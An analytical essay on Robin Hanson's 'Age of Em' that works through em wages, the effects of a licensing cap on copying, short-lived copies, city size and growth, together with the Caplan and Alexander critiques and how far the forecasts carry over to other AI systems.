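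Caplan objected on Econlib that income has almost no correlation with conservatism, since richer people and societies are more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. Hanson replied that he had explained which kind of conservatism he meant and had cited studies linking national culture to wealth. Those studies compare countries, so they are weak evidence about how a fall in income would affect copies of the same person.

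Higher pay would remove this reason to expect farmer-like values. But Hanson also expects ems to be religious and married because he thinks such people are more productive, and employers would value productivity at any wage.

The prediction about computer code depends on programmers' wages. Programmers today often write code that is quick to produce but wastes computing time, because their time costs much more. If an hour of an em programmer's work cost little more than the hardware that ran the em, it would be worth spending many more hours to make a program run faster.

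### What competition does without poverty

Employers want the best workers whether those workers are rich or poor, and high pay makes a small advantage more valuable. If the best em is 3 percent more productive than the runner-up, it can charge an extra 6 cents an hour when pay is $2 and an extra 60 cents when pay is $20. A few clans would therefore still do most of the work if copying were limited and permits went to the highest bidder, but not if a government gave every clan the same number of permits.

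Competition could also improve the law without making anyone poor. In *Rules*, another chapter of the book, Hanson notes that where enforcement is weak, competition rewards cheating as well as honest success. An em city would therefore gain more from effective courts and police. For example, a copy of a police officer could search someone's private files, report only whether they show a crime, and then end. This requires cheap copying and trustworthy officers, but the officers could be well paid.

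### What follows from physics

Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed, for speeds from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. He also expects the body that feels natural to an em to shrink in proportion to its speed. At a thousand times human speed, that body would be about two millimetres tall.

Speed also limits how far apart ems can live. Light takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel 15 kilometres and back, which feels like a tenth of a second to an em running a thousand times faster than a human. People notice conversational delays longer than about a tenth of a second, so Hanson estimates that ems this fast can meet virtually without a noticeable delay only within 15 kilometres of each other.

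None of these predictions depends on wages, and neither does the need to remove heat. The cooling pipes might bring in an ice slurry and carry out nearly boiling water. Limiting the number of ems would make the city smaller, but pipes would still fill about half of it.

### If pay were ten times running cost

Suppose a world government licenses so few hours of digital work that each hour sells for $20 but costs only $2 to run. If the government gives the licences to the ems, they keep the $18 difference. At an auction, bidders would offer up to $18 for each hour's licence, leaving the ems as poor as they were before licensing.

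An em can now pay for a day of hardware by working 2 hours and 24 minutes. If it works six hours, it earns $120 and has $72 left after paying for its hardware. Ems chosen for their love of work might still work 12 hours a day, but they would not have to.

Hanson estimates that short-lived copies cut costs by a factor of two or three, because a copy that ends with the working day needs no hardware for rest. Its hardware costs $16 for an eight-hour day or $24 for a 12-hour day, compared with $48 for an em that runs around the clock.

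The disadvantage is that the copy's experience is lost. Suppose a day's experience would make a lawyer 0.02 percent more productive over her next 10,000 hours of work, a gain equal to two hours' work. At $6 an hour, that is worth $12, less than the $32 saved by using a short-lived copy. At $20 an hour it is worth $40, so it pays to keep a lawyer who remembers what she learned. At that wage, short-lived copies would mainly do work that teaches them little.

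But this depends on what the law limits. If the government limited how many ems could run at once, rather than their working hours, a sleeping lawyer would still use a permit worth $18 an hour. Running her all day would cost $480, including the permit, compared with $160 for a copy that ran for eight hours. Short-lived copies would again cost a third as much and would probably do most of the work. If every new copy needed a permanent permit, there would be almost no short-lived copies.

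**Population.** With an elasticity of labour demand of 1.5, employers buy about one thirty-second as many hours at $20 as at $2. If free copying would keep a trillion short-lived workers running, the cap would reduce that to about 32 billion. If ems under the cap worked six hours a day and kept running for the other 18, the same hours of work would be spread over about 126 billion ems. If pay would have stopped falling at $8 without the cap, the cap would cut hours of work only to about a quarter.

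When a reader asked what such a huge population would produce, Hanson answered in the comments on Econlib that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist. For ems, that means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication. The reader later objected, in another Econlib discussion, that ems have nothing like the sexual desire behind human population growth, and that people build hardware for a purpose, not just to run more software. But investors could still make more ems for profit. If copying were capped, a larger share of output could go to things that ems or humans enjoy.

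**City size.** If a city's hardware shrinks in proportion to its population and the city keeps its shape, it becomes roughly a third to a half as wide, for example 9 to 15 kilometres across instead of 30. Any two ems running at a thousand times human speed in the smaller city could meet virtually without noticing a delay. Ems would still have good reasons to live close together, but richer ones might buy extra hardware to run faster in their free time, which would make the city larger.

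**Growth.** Most growth in Hanson's forecast comes from adding ems, so fixing their number through licences would stop most of it. Innovation would continue, but a fixed number of researchers would progress more slowly as ideas became harder to find.

If the government issued more licences whenever pay rose above ten times running cost, the economy might grow almost as fast as it would without a cap. The workforce would be about five doublings smaller at any given time, or five months behind if it doubled every month. Growth would also depend on whether the ems invested or spent their extra income.

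The government would have to keep adjusting the cap as computing became cheaper. If running cost fell to $1 an hour, the government would have to license about 2.8 times as many hours of work to bring pay down to $10. It would also have to deal with slavery. *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* warned that many people would be tempted to run hidden slaves if pay were ten times running cost, as it would be here.

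### The book's own variations

Near the end of the book, Hanson briefly discusses more than a dozen departures from his main scenario. Most of them leave the wage argument intact. For example, if many more clans were viable, his forecast of about 1,000 would be wrong, but competition would be stronger. If ems could merge their minds, short-lived copies could pass on what they learned, which would give even more reason to use them. Faster progress in other AI would shorten the em era and add another kind of cheap worker.

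Two of the variations could weaken free competition by accident. If each clan's brains needed hardware specific to that clan, a lender could not easily rent a bankrupt copy's computer to another clan, so loans for new copies would cost more. If computers were harder to secure, thieves could steal trained minds more often, and clans would have less reason to pay for training.

Laws restricting copying and stronger global governance are the variations that could keep wages above subsistence. Hanson doubts that the world will achieve such control soon, but his chapter on politics contains reasons to think that strong central rule would be easier among ems than humans. An em leader could run faster than everyone else and fill sensitive posts with copies of herself.

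A ruler could also reassure suspicious citizens with what Hanson calls a safe. A copy of the ruler and a copy of a citizen enter a sealed program, where the ruler's copy explains her secret reasons. The program outputs only a yes or no, showing whether the citizen's copy agreed. These methods could help a ruler enforce any policy, including a cap on copying.

Hanson also expects gradual changes during the em era even without new laws. In *Variations*, the top few clans slowly gain a larger share of jobs and capital, partly by chance and partly as employers learn which clans do each job best. Computing gets cheaper, so the population (counted in proportion to speed) grows faster than the economy. Typical speeds may slowly fall as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them. Pay also falls with the price of computing, and this is the only one of these changes that depends on wages being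 close to hardware costs.

### What Caplan disputes

In a post on Econlib, Caplan called the Malthusian model "the eye of the storm" in Hanson's analysis. He thought the model was a colossal failure for biological humans but would apply once people could copy minds like software. So he accepted that pay would fall and objected to other parts of the forecast.

Caplan and Hanson disagree about how fast an em economy would grow. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's present growth rate, because faster growth runs into more bottlenecks, such as zoning rules and scarce natural resources. Hanson answered that the same reasoning would have ruled out the great accelerations that came with farming and industry. Binder estimates from industrial data that the economy would double every 1.2 to 2.2 years, which is far faster than Caplan expects but far slower than the one-month doubling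 time Hanson predicts.

Their other main disagreement is about what ems would be like. Caplan argued that employers would copy the most "robot-like" humans and treat them as slaves, which would make at least 90 percent of the book's details wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan did so in *Hanson's Predictions*, published on Bet On It, and lowered his estimate to 80 percent.

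Hanson rescored the test in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He set aside four of the 23 quoted passages as misunderstandings or as claims that Caplan had not judged. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the other 19, or 63 percent. Six of those disagreements came from Caplan's belief that ems would have little personality and no life apart from their owners' wishes. Without those six disagreements, the figure would be 31 percent.

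None of the 12 disagreements was about how much ems earn. The disagreements suggest that many of Hanson's social predictions depend on a fourth assumption, that ems keep ordinary human personalities and largely run their own lives. Five pages are a small sample, but this assumption could clearly fail even if the other three held.

The dispute about slavery also affects what a cap on copying would do. Caplan thinks terror can motivate even complex work when workers can't quit, citing the scientists who built Stalin's nuclear bomb. Hanson thinks pain suits only simple jobs, and replied that it is not what motivates the few hundred most productive people alive. Caplan answered that research on motivation mostly covers people who are free to leave. This is a fair criticism of Hanson's evidence, but Caplan's single example is also weak evidence.

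In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that the first scans would destroy the original brain, so the first people scanned would have to expect decent treatment, unless someone killed them against their will. That might protect the first ems, but it gives less assurance about later copies. If Caplan is right, owners would keep the extra $18 an hour under the cap, and their ems would have no more leisure than before.

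### Alexander's worry about what work removes

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander liked the book, and Hanson says that Alexander's *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016) accepts most of his predictions given the scenario. But Alexander expects competition to go further. He thinks employers would adjust emulated brains slightly to remove sexual desire, and use stimulants to stop the mind from wandering, until ems thought about nothing except their task. He doubts that their consciousness would then mean much.

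Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that many of these supposed distractions are useful. Workers who take breaks get more done, apparently for reasons that have little to do with motivation. People whose minds wander notice hidden problems and opportunities, and people who neglect their relationships with colleagues often lose out to those who don't. These points are persuasive about the people employers would copy first, but they don't show that every human trait would stay useful once engineers had tried many alternatives.

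A commenter there pointed out that an em that did the same work with 10 percent less processing power could take over a whole industry. That is most likely at subsistence pay, where the saving of 20 cents an hour is a tenth of the wage, compared with 1 percent at $20 an hour. A cap would therefore weaken the pressure to strip minds down to save hardware. But it would increase the reward for getting more work out of each licensed hour, since 10 percent more output would be worth $2 instead of 20 cents. Whether a cap protected the traits Alexander values would depend on whether workers or employers chose the adjustments.

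### AI systems that are not emulations

The predictions based on copying carry over best to other AI. A company can train a model once and run many copies, and its data centres need cooling whoever collects the profits. Cost may be less closely proportional to speed for other AI, because an emulated brain can split its work among many processors, while some other programs have to work step by step. Tiny bodies would suit fast robots too, but engineers could also slow the software to suit a larger body.

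Much of what Hanson says about competition also applies to AI models. Buyers will favour the best systems, so a few models could do most of the work, as he expects a few clans to. A cap would also have similar effects on the number of workers, city size and growth, but the extra $18 an hour would go to the companies that own the software. A high price would still tempt thieves to run stolen copies, whether or not those copies could suffer.

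The predictions about daily life mostly don't apply to AI other than ems. Short-lived copies save a factor of two or three for ems, but they save nothing for software that never sleeps. Software without human drives also need not want leisure or become religious when it is poor. The prediction about computer code still applies, because it depends only on programming being cheap relative to computing. Caplan wrote on Econlib that he expects only a modest difference between ems and other AI, since employers would choose robot-like people to emulate. If he is right, Hanson's predictions about love and religion would fail for ems as well.

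Forecasts of AI's effects over the next few years are far more modest than Hanson's. In the most extreme scenario of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030. An economy that doubled every month would grow that much in 12 days. In these scenarios, pay for cognitive work grows more slowly than it would without AI, while pay for other work grows faster because machines have not yet replaced the people who do it.
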